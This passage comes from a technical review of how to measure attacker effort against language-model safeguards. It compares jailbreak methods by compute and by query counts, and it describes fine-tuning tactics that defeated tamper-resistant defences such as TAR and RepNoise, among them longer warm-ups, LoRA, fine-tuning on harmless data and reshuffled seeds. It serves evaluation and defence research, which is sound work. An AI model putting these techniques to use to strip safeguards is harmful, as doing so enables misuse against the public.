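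The other summary is average efficiency, meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of compute, even for attacks that never reach 50%. On the most resistant Tulu 3 model, neither GCG nor PAIR succeeded on half the requests, but PAIR was seven times as efficient as GCG. The paper defines average efficiency as the area under the curve divided by the maximum compute. That would give the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP. The calculation apparently includes another division by compute that the formula omits, so the values are safer to compare within the paper than with results from other papers.

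### When the attack changes the order of the models

The table gives $C_{@0.5}$ in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets, for 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Tulu 3 is an open 8B model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The stages after the base model are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety.

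| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 SFT | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

For Tulu 3, compute and success rates mostly lead to the same conclusions. SFT gave the most robust version, and the later stages reduced that robustness under all three attacks. On the DPO version, however, PAIR broke more requests than templates within ten steps, 75% against 67%, but needed about twice the compute to break half of them.

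Which of the two Qwen models is harder to break depends on the attack. Safety training raised $C_{@0.5}$ under PAIR and templates, but under GCG it made the model easier to break at every level of compute. *Risk Under Pressure* attributes this to the training data. SafeRL learned from adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG finds strings unlike anything a person would write. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

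Under PAIR, the models' ranking also depends on the compute budget. The original Qwen3-4B resisted better at low compute and SafeRL resisted better at higher compute, so an evaluator who reported only one point on the curve could reach either conclusion. Even for one model and one attack, a single figure leaves out large differences between categories of harm. With templates, SafeRL's $C_{@0.5}$ was about five times as high for the category that required the most compute as for the one that required the least.

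The broad patterns also held on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 requests, but some of those requests come from HarmBench, which weakens the confirmation.

### What the FLOPs total includes

The published formula and the published totals are inconsistent. The judge has 8 billion parameters, and the paper gives its input as about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. Under the formula, a single judge call would take about $2 \times 8\cdot10^9 \times 2{,}000$ FLOPs, or 32 TFLOPs, but the paper reports only 9.2 TFLOPs for the entire template attack on the Tulu 3 base model.

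The most likely explanation is that the stated lengths are in characters. English averages about four characters per token, and dividing every length by four brings the computation for one step close to the reported totals for the base model. One step was probably enough for the attack to succeed on half the requests to that model.

| One step against an 8B target | Lengths read as tokens | Lengths read as characters | Reported $C_{@0.5}$, Tulu 3 base |
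|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 36 TFLOPs | 9 TFLOPs | 9.2 TFLOPs |
| GCG | 246 TFLOPs | 61 TFLOPs | 59.3 TFLOPs |

The paper's appendix supports this reading. The judge's instructions run to roughly 1,200 characters, and the evaluation code cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the reply to 1,500. The whole input is therefore at most about 3,700 characters, or fewer than 1,000 tokens of ordinary English. If this reading is right, the totals for GCG are probably somewhat low, because they are based on only about 25 tokens for the request and suffix together, and the suffix alone starts at 20.

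The judge accounts for about 8 of the 9 TFLOPs in a template step. Whether to count it depends on how the attack is run. PAIR uses the verdict on each attempt to guide the next one, so the judge is part of the attack. Someone trying templates by hand can read the replies instead of running a judge.

The judge matters even more for the paper's conclusion about model size. Between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, $C_{@0.5}$ rose from 20 to 400 TFLOPs for GCG, but only from 8.2 to 22.8 for templates. *Risk Under Pressure* concludes that size protects well against GCG and hardly at all against templates. But the compute for a forward pass is proportional to the number of parameters, so the same number of GCG candidates would need 15 times as much compute on the larger model even if it were no harder to break. Dividing the 20-fold rise by 15 gives a rise of only about 1.3-fold per parameter.

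That correction goes too far, however, because the judge costs the same whatever the size of the target. On the 0.5B model, it accounts for about 8 of the roughly 11 TFLOPs in a GCG step. Dividing each total by the estimated cost of a step suggests that GCG needed just under 2 steps on the small model and about 7 on the large one, a 4-fold rise. Templates went from about 1 step to 2.6. So the larger model did resist both attacks better, by factors of roughly 4 and 2.5, and most of the contrast between 20-fold and 2.8-fold comes from the price of a step. (These are rough figures, since they rely on the inferred text lengths.)

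The 20-fold figure is still the right one for estimating how much more computation an attacker needs, but it doesn't mean the model is 20 times more resistant. An attacker can sometimes avoid the extra computation by searching on a smaller model. Suffixes found on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, although no amount of extra searching within the ten-step limit brought that near 50%.

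### Counting responses from the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) argues against combining an attacker's resources into a single FLOPs total. Outsiders can't measure a closed model's FLOPs because they don't know its size. The resources also aren't interchangeable. An attacker can run their own rewriting model all night without anyone noticing, but every query to a commercial model uses up quota and gives the provider another chance to suspend the account.

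He and colleagues propose to compare attacks at equal numbers of target calls. Every prompt attack has to query the target, and anyone can count the responses. Each generated response counts as one call, including refusals, blocked replies and responses to warm-up queries. Ten samples requested at once count as ten calls. The measure ASR@$B$ is the share of requests broken within $B$ calls. They also count attacker calls, meaning responses from the attacker's own language model, but report them separately.

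The difference between the two proposals is easier to see in a formula. Let $n_T$, $n_A$ and $n_J$ be the numbers of calls to the target, the attacker model and the judge. Any single cost is a weighted sum,

$$\text{cost} = w_T n_T + w_A n_A + w_J n_J.$$

FLOPs accounting sets each weight to $2NL$ for its model and adds terms for extra passes such as GCG's. Target-call accounting sets $w_T=1$ and the other weights to zero, so it can omit much of the computation. For example, ten GCG steps produce only ten responses but also require 1,280 forward passes to score candidates. He and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their protocol to black-box attacks, which use only the target's inputs and outputs.

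They tested 11 such attacks with budgets of up to 100 calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared Best-of-N with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an attacker model develops several series of rewrites and drops the weak ones. After 5 calls, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

That final lead amounts to nine requests out of 200, but the same reversal appears in the average over five target models on JailbreakBench:

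| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the target models and found that the curves' general shapes were stable, but some small gaps at a single budget were not. Their resampling doesn't cover the judge's false positives, which could explain part of Best-of-N's lead at larger budgets.

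ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in another task, ranks first at every budget in the table, partly because it makes many attacker calls before it calls the target. A filter checks each rewritten prompt and can send it back for another rewrite. To succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of 1 target call and an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls.

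Whether ReNeLLM or PAIR has the lower total depends on how heavily target calls are weighted relative to attacker calls. If both attacks used their full target budgets, ReNeLLM would make 12 fewer target calls and about 10.3 more attacker calls. Its total would then be lower whenever a target call counts for more than about 0.86 attacker calls. An attacker worried about losing an account would weight a target call far above that, while one running a small open model at home might weight it lower. The count of attacker calls also leaves out ReNeLLM's filter, which is a language model, so a full FLOPs count would favour PAIR more.

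He and colleagues present such results as a Pareto frontier. An attack is on the frontier if no other attack uses less of one resource without using more of the other. At 60% success, four of the seven attacks that use an attacker model were on it. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and one other remained. A frontier seems better than a single total when the attacker is unknown, though it often won't identify a single best attack.

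Counting target calls also treats short and long calls alike, and He and colleagues allowed reasoning models three times as many tokens per call as other models. They acknowledge that their count also leaves out token use, API prices and the work of writing templates by hand. The last omission is large, because one set of eight handwritten templates broke an average of 90.7% of HarmBench requests within eight calls, without an attacker model. Neither scale includes the months someone may have spent devising those templates.

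The ranking also depends on the target model. With 20 calls and a stricter judge, TAP beat ReNeLLM on GPT-5 by 50% to 31%, but ReNeLLM won on Gemini 3.1 Pro by 54% to 12%.

### How success grows with more tries

Success curves can cross because additional tries don't help every attack equally. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when an attacker keeps sampling replies to the same prompt. If $P$ is the chance that one reply is safe, which varies from request to request, the share of requests broken within $k$ independent tries is

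$$\Pi_k = 1-\mathbb{E}[P^k],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests.

For large $k$, the requests that matter most are those the model refuses most reliably. Suppose $P$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a few requests are almost perfectly safe. The share of requests still unbroken after $k$ tries is then $\int_0^1 p^k\,dp = 1/(k+1)$, or about 1% after 100 tries. If an attack reduces the maximum so that $P$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the share becomes $0.9^k/(k+1)$, which is less than one in a million after 100 tries. The ratio between the two shares is much smaller after 10 tries, when they are about 9% and 3%.

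Halder and colleagues derive the general form. If the highest possible value of $P$ is $e^{-\mu}$, and $\nu$ describes how rare requests near that ceiling are, then for a constant $C$

$$1-\Pi_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

When $\mu=0$, some requests remain almost perfectly safe and the share of unbroken requests falls slowly, as a power of $k$. When $\mu>0$, even the best-defended request has a fixed chance of failing on each attempt, and that share falls exponentially.

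In their experiments on Llama and OLMo models, plain requests followed the slow pattern, and adding a suffix found by GCG could produce the fast one. The suffix moved Llama 3.2 3B well away from the slow pattern, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to it even under attack. The value of an extra call therefore depends on both the attack and the model, so doubling the number of calls can't be converted into a fixed amount of additional robustness.

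The formula assumes independent samples from a fixed prompt, so it doesn't directly describe PAIR or TAP, which change the prompt in response to earlier replies. Halder and colleagues also did not test it on He and colleagues' curves. But it shows how an attack that looks weak after five tries can be the strongest after a hundred.

### Limiting how strange the prompt may be

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed combining FLOPs with a limit on the prompt, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They observed that some attacks produce readable text while others produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch. Comparing their success rates directly gives the gibberish attacks an advantage they might not have in practice.

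Their filter uses a bigram model, which estimates how likely each token is to follow the one before it by counting pairs in a trillion tokens of text. For a window of eight tokens, $w_1$ to $w_8$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt passes only if every such window has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of windows of natural text meet. Because the bigram model is just a table of counts, the limit is the same for every target, which wouldn't be true if perplexity were computed with the target itself.

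Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten models. PRS searches at random for a suffix to use with a handwritten template. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST try to keep the prompt fairly readable. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack | No limit | Limit added, attack unchanged | Limit added, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
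| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG with the limit and no adaptation, but its ten rows average about 1%.)

When the researchers added the filter without changing the attacks, the two strongest attacks became the two weakest. When they modified each attack to search only among prompts that pass the filter, the original order returned. The middle column, which shows the unmodified attacks with the filter, mostly measures which attacks happened to pass a filter their inventors didn't know about. It is therefore not good evidence that readable attacks are the real threat. Any comparison that adds a constraint has to let every attack adapt to it.

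The limit is also a biased measure of strangeness. It rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29% of their German translations and 69% of their Finnish translations, even though the translations were ordinary sentences. The bigram counts come from a collection that is officially English-only.

In the same experiments, PRS broke Llama 2 7B on 62% of the first 50 requests with either of two filters. It needed a median of about 52,000 TFLOPs with the bigram filter and 234,000 TFLOPs, about 4.5 times as much, with a filter based on the target model's own perplexity. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that increasing the resources an attacker needs could be as effective as lowering their success rate. By that reasoning, the second filter is the better defence. But Boreiko and colleagues think it creates a false sense of security, because tests with limited computation would miss attacks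 that work just as well when given enough.

A 4.5-fold increase probably deters some attackers, particularly those who need many prompts. But it's a poor basis for calling a model robust, since computing gets cheaper and attackers find more efficient searches. At a minimum, an evaluator should show whether the defence lowered the final success rate or only made attacks take longer to succeed.

Boreiko and colleagues also point out that copying a jailbreak from the internet takes zero FLOPs. PRS and AutoDAN both start from ready-made text, so their totals omit any computation used to find that text. Boreiko and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that developers will soon patch well-known prompts. This argument is reasonable for closed models but not for open-weight ones.

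### Fine-tuning costs once

The number of target calls is a poor measure of effort for tampering attacks. Fine-tuning may require no response from the target until the attacker asks their first harmful question. If the altered model answers it, the whole attack has used one call, however long training took. A limit on prompt perplexity doesn't help, because the attacker can ask the question in plain English. Testers can use FLOPs to measure both prompt and tampering attacks, as long as they count tokens as well as steps.

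Che and colleagues recorded the number of passes they used to develop each of their attacks on models derived from Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Perturbing activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the longest fine-tuning run in the table takes the equivalent of 48 forward passes and the longest GCG search takes 25,700, more than 500 times as many. But the passes process different numbers of tokens. A fine-tuning pass with eight examples of 512 tokens processes 4,096 tokens. If GCG's strings averaged 100 tokens (an assumption, since the paper doesn't give their length), the GCG search would use only about 13 times as many FLOPs. Che and colleagues caution that passes don't map consistently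 to FLOPs.

Their list of training settings also includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples, more than the 16 steps in the table. Because batch sizes differ, computation isn't proportional to the number of steps. One step on 64 full-length examples uses half as much computation as 16 steps on eight examples each.

The number of requests matters as well, because fine-tuning is a one-off cost, while an attacker who uses GCG in its usual form pays again for each new request. Suppose someone fine-tunes an 8B model on 128 examples of 512 tokens, which is 65,536 tokens in all. Training costs $2NL$ for the forward passes and $4NL$ for the backward passes, so the total is

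$$6 \times 8\cdot10^9 \times 65{,}536 \approx 3.15\cdot10^{15}\ \text{FLOPs},$$

or about 3,150 TFLOPs. If a prompt attack costs $c$ per request and the fine-tuned model costs $g$ to answer one, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{3{,}150}{c-g}$$

requests, with $c$ and $g$ in TFLOPs. On Tulu 3 DPO, $C_{@0.5}$ was 521 TFLOPs for GCG, 80 for PAIR and 41 for templates. Ignoring $g$, which is about 1 TFLOP by the same accounting, fine-tuning overtakes GCG after about 6 requests, PAIR after 39 and templates after 77. An attacker with one question should use a template, and one with a thousand should fine-tune.

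These break-even points are illustrative, and some change a lot under different assumptions. The computation counted for prompt attacks is the amount needed to break half the requests. If the fine-tuned model answered nearly all of them, fine-tuning's advantage in computation per successful answer would be about twice as large. But nobody in these studies fine-tuned Tulu 3 DPO on those 128 examples, so its success rate is an assumption.

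Leaving out the judge changes the comparison with templates most. By the estimates above, about 4.5 template attempts take 41 TFLOPs, of which the target uses only about 4.5. An attacker who reads the replies instead of running a judge would have to make roughly 900 requests before fine-tuning took less computation. The figure for GCG would barely change, because the judge accounts for little of its computation.

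GCG's figure of 521 TFLOPs also comes from runs limited to ten steps, whereas GCG usually runs for hundreds. With a long search, prompting can take far more computation than fine-tuning. Even without a filter, the median PRS attack in Boreiko and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B used about 34,000 TFLOPs for a single request, enough for about ten fine-tuning runs of the size in the example. But a universal prompt, like those Che and colleagues built, can be reused across requests, so the search, like fine-tuning, has to be done only once.

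The 3,150 TFLOPs figure covers one successful training run. It leaves out failed runs and the search for good settings, which could multiply the total many times. It also leaves out the attacker's money, time and access to the weights. LoRA would reduce the computation by up to about a third, because the attacker doesn't have to compute updates for the frozen weights.

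## Measuring the effort behind a fine-tuning attack

Developers of fine-tuning defences usually report how many training steps their safeguard survives. To judge that number, a reader needs to know the batch size, learning rate, training data, example length, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and which weights the attacker trained.

### What a step contains

If a run takes $T$ steps with $B$ examples per step and an average of $L$ tokens per example, it processes

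$$D = T \times B \times L$$

tokens. With 8 examples of 128 tokens per step, 500 steps cover 512,000 tokens. With 64 examples of 2,048 tokens, the same 500 steps cover about 65.5 million, which is 128 times as many.

Published runs also differ a lot. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimated the computation used in their attacks on two defended models. RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its activations on harmful material into noise, protected a 7B Llama 2 model, and TAR protected an 8B Llama 3 model. The RepNoise step counts in the table are calculated from the number of examples and the batch size.

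| Defence and training data | Steps | Examples per step | Examples processed | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 1,000 harmful examples | 250 | 4 | 1,000 | $8.8\cdot10^{15}$ |
| RepNoise, 10,000 harmful examples | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 | $9.0\cdot10^{16}$ |
| RepNoise, 100 harmless examples, 25 passes | 50 | 64 | 2,500 | $4.2\cdot10^{16}$ |
| TAR, dangerous biology text | 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 | $4.4\cdot10^{17}$ |
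| TAR, same text, larger batch | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | $8.9\cdot10^{17}$ |
| TAR, harmless text | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | $2.5\cdot10^{18}$ |

The three attacks on TAR have the same number of steps, but the largest used almost six times as much computation as the smallest. By the $6ND$ rule for training an $N$-parameter model, that is roughly 52 million tokens against 9 million. For RepNoise, the 50-step attack used nearly five times the computation of the 250-step attack, so ranking those two by steps gives the opposite order from ranking them by FLOPs. (Qi and colleagues vouch for these figures only to the nearest order of magnitude.)

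Equal steps can also move the weights by very different distances. With Adam-type optimizers, which most of these attacks use, one step moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate $\eta_t$, so after $T$ steps

$$|\theta_T-\theta_0| \lesssim \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

In 500 steps, a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move a weight by about 0.0005, and a rate of $10^{-3}$ can move it by about 0.5. The actual distance is usually shorter because successive updates partly cancel. With LoRA, the learning rate applies to the small matrices $B$ and $A$, so the same rate changes $W$ by a different amount than in full fine-tuning.

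### How the durability claims fared

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and described it as the first method to withstand the paper's own rigorous tests. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on 28 attacks. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

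Qi and colleagues first ran some of these attacks five times each with the developers' own code and settings, changing only the random order of the training examples. In the original TAR tests, two 1,000-step attacks had left accuracy on WMDP-Bio near the 25% expected from guessing, and another had raised it to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, compared with about 71% for the original Llama model. RepNoise also failed in some runs. At the two higher learning rates of the three its developers had tested, the best run made the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

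The random order of the examples therefore changed the conclusion, even though the steps, tokens, learning rate and computation stayed the same. An attacker can repeat the run with reshuffled examples and keep the best model.

Small changes to the learning-rate schedule made the attacks on TAR more reliable. TAR seems to work partly by making the gradients very large at the start of fine-tuning, so that the first few updates damage the model. Attackers can counter this with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. One of the original attacks used a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant rate, and sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and replaced the constant rate with a cosine decay, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy.

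Both versions took 1,000 steps and the same amount of computation. If the peak learning rate is $\eta$ and the cosine curve ends at zero, the learning rates add up to about $985\eta$ for the original attack and $500\eta$ for the new one. The new attack was more successful even though it could move the weights only about half as far, so adding up the learning rates doesn't solve the problem with using step count to measure strength.

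Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA also largely broke TAR, and took about 20% less computation. TAR's developers had reported this result, but only 2 of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main table gave the average over all 28. If, for example, the two LoRA attacks raised accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like near-complete resistance, even though an attacker would use LoRA and reach 65%.

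Attacks on both defences also worked more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a standard training library. RepNoise's original code had trained the model to predict padding, the filler tokens that make all examples in a batch equally long, so part of each update served no purpose. This may explain some of the difference. Because of such differences in code, two runs with the same listed settings may not be the same attack.

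The attacker doesn't necessarily need harmful data either. Fine-tuning on harmless text restored much of TAR's lost accuracy, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. Harmless text could hardly have restored knowledge that the model no longer had. Attacking an early version of TAR didn't require any training. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's chat format and took the answer from the full reply, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. A later version fixed this weakness but produced much more garbled answers to ordinary biology questions.

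These tests show that the claim of 5,000 steps was too strong. They don't show when TAR starts to fail, because the runs against it lasted 1,000 steps. The abstract of the published version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". That is closer to the several hundred steps that outside testers have found for the best defences, according to the review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

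The gap between thousands and hundreds probably comes mostly from who chooses the attack settings. Developers often test a fixed set of attacks, sometimes the kind they trained the defence against, while outsiders can adapt the attack once they have seen the defence. Qi and colleagues suggest making more modest claims, modelled on burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could claim that a defence withstands 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning within stated ranges of batch size, learning rate and warm-up, and make no claim about LoRA.

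### Recovery within 16 steps

Unlearning methods that aren't specifically designed to resist fine-tuning attacks can fail after much less fine-tuning. Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP-Bio from every method that had preserved the model's utility. They describe all their fine-tuning runs as taking at most 16 steps and 128 examples. However, four of the nine runs in their list of settings used 400 examples and took 25 or 50 steps, so recovering that much accuracy may have taken more than 16 steps for some methods. The list also gives 25 steps for one run that should take 50, since it makes two passes over 400 examples with a batch size of 16.

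This discrepancy doesn't affect the recovery after a single 64-example step. That recovery exceeded 25 points for six of the eight methods, although the examples came from harmless biology papers and totaled at most 32,768 tokens. Such a quick recovery suggests the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge.

TAR resisted eight of the nine fine-tuning attacks in these tests, meaning that accuracy rose by no more than 10 points, but it had also ruined the model's writing. Qi and colleagues achieved a much larger recovery, which is consistent with these results because their runs were at least 20 times as long. If TAR works mainly by disrupting the first few updates, it should look strongest against very short attacks.

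### Searching for the strongest attack

Because small changes in settings matter so much, Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to search for good settings for each model. It includes nine attacks. Three train the model on harmful examples, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or a French translation of the data. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which add different trick phrases to the harmful examples. Two train on harmless text from books, to test how much safety an ordinary user might remove by accident. The last is an embedding attack, which optimizes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

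For each fine-tuning attack, the program that chooses the 40 settings bases later choices on earlier results. It varies the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, the step limit from 16 to 1,024, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. Hossain and colleagues then keep the most harmful run that stays within their 10% limit on the drop in MMLU-Pro score. They measure harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

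All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended between 0.86 and 0.90, so their scores barely distinguish them. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models (those further trained to act as assistants) were usually less harmful than their base versions, while the reverse was true for Llama 3. The post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base versions, but their harmful answers were better written.

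The size of the Qwen3 gap also depends on whether the tester reports the average or the worst attack. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and the base version 0.84. Under the worst attack for each, they scored 0.85 and 0.89, so post-training appeared to help half as much against an attacker who picks the best method. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that the success of attacks depends heavily on the model and doesn't change steadily with its size, so a step count measured on one model is a poor guide to another.

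Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed the average harmfulness after attack by at most 0.04 on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others badly damaged the Llama models without preventing most of the harm. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

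Some of these defences looked much better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. If each step used 16 examples, that is about 20 harmful examples in total. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings, the weak attack's score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The full LoRA attack still scored at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences they tuned. So Booster may protect a fine-tuning service that screens out most harmful data, but it offers little protection for weights that anyone can download.

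The amount of data also matters when the number of trials stays the same. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 70 trials per variant, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to 0.70. Letting the search choose among more optimizers didn't help.

### Counting the search as effort

The winning run in TamperBench takes at most 1,024 steps, but the search that finds it takes many more. If the search chose each of the six step limits equally often, its 40 runs would average about 333 steps each and total about 13,300. Each run also needs a test of harmfulness and utility.

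Whether an attacker has to do that search depends on what others have published. An attacker may need dozens of runs against a new defence, but only one when copying a known recipe. A tester should therefore report the effort of the final run and of the search separately, as lower and upper estimates of the effort an attacker would need.

Comparing the best of $k$ runs with a single run makes any attack look stronger, just as comparing 392 outputs with one does. If each run succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent runs succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of 40 almost always does. At that rate, the attacker needs five runs on average to succeed once, so an attack with 1,000-step runs takes about 5,000 steps per success.

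Testers who have already done $n$ runs with independently chosen settings can estimate what a smaller search would have found. With the scores sorted from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(n)}$, the expected best of $k$ runs is

$$\hat M_k=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_{(i)}.$$

Suppose five runs recover accuracies of 25%, 26%, 30%, 45% and 62%. The estimate is 37.6% for one run, 46.9% for the best of two and 62% for the best of five. All three estimates are for the same attack, so a comparison has to use the same $k$, or the same total computation, for each attack. The formula doesn't apply to TamperBench's search, because it uses earlier scores to choose later settings. For that search, the tester can plot the best score so far against the number of runs.

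TamperBench doesn't try the same number of settings for every attack. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 for each fine-tuning attack but only one published setting for the embedding attack, because a single run of it takes about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The embedding attack produced comparatively little harm on the 7B and 8B models. It may be a weaker attack, but each fine-tuning attack also received about five times as much compute in total.

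A useful report of a search would state:

- the range of each setting and how the tester chose values within it
- the number of runs, including failures, and their total tokens or FLOPs
- the rule for choosing the winner, including any limit on lost utility
- the best score after different numbers of runs
- the winning model's score on new questions, and how often the same settings work with other random seeds

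The last item separates two kinds of luck. A model that scores well only because the test questions happened to suit it is no better for the attacker. But if a lucky random seed produced a model that really is more harmful, the attacker can save it and use it indefinitely, so defenders can't dismiss that result as noise.

Even a long list of settings can leave the length of a run unclear. TamperBench lists step limits of up to 1,024 but also specifies one pass over 1,350 examples, which takes about 85 steps on a single GPU with 16 examples per step. Runs with higher limits either repeated the data or stopped early. Reporting the number of tokens processed in each run would show which happened.

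### Scoring the whole run

Testing a model only before and after an attack can hide how long its safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, give the example of a model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing and another that fails at step 50. Both may end in the same state, but the one that lasted longer is more resistant. They therefore test every 100 steps and calculate a tamper resistance integral,

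$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt,$$

where safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so the calculation apparently also divides by the length of the run.

Multiplying the two scores penalizes a defence that ruins the model. TAR had the highest safety of the three defended Llama models but ranked last of 11 models overall. Its average safety score of 0.917 means it answered only about 8% of the dangerous questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably failing to give valid answers, which this measure counts as safety. A better measure would give no extra credit for scoring below chance.

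Being capable and never having known much dangerous biology also raise a model's score on the integral, though neither is resistance to tampering. Small differences in score mean little because each test has 100 questions. For example, the Llama model with latent adversarial training, a defence that trains against disturbances of the activations, scored 0.321, while the undefended comparison model, a slightly different version of Llama, scored 0.316.

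Dahlgren and Muhamed fix and report the batch size, learning rate and maximum example length, so step counts can be compared within their study. Their 500 steps cover at most 8.2 million tokens, fewer than the shortest attack on TAR in the table above. A model that keeps a high score for all 500 steps could still fail under one of those longer attacks.

### When the knowledge was never there

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, takes a different approach to tamper resistance by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. If the filter works, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of uncovering it. Tokens of relevant text are then a more natural measure of effort than training steps, because a thousand steps on unrelated text shouldn't help. We can check this by fine-tuning the filtered model on harmless text and seeing whether the dangerous knowledge returns,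 as it did with TAR.

TamperBench could test such models, but its published experiments cover only defences based on refusal. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that carefully chosen training data may explain why Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini ranked first in their comparison, though they didn't test this explanation.

A measure of resistance to fine-tuning, even one in tokens, covers only some of the attacks available to a person who has the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activations with much less effort than retraining it would take. If one of those attacks works, the number of training steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of the least effort needed to get around it.

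## Counting expert time, money and access

Skill, time and access to the weights are more likely than computation to limit an attacker. The fine-tuning run on 128 examples, for instance, takes about 3,150 TFLOPs. A graphics processor (GPU) that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations per second would finish it in roughly half a minute, which would cost about three cents if the GPU rents for three dollars an hour.

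### Points for attack potential

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Its evaluators rate an attack by its "attack potential", which they calculate by giving points for five factors and adding them up. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which is also the standard ISO/IEC 18045, describes the method.

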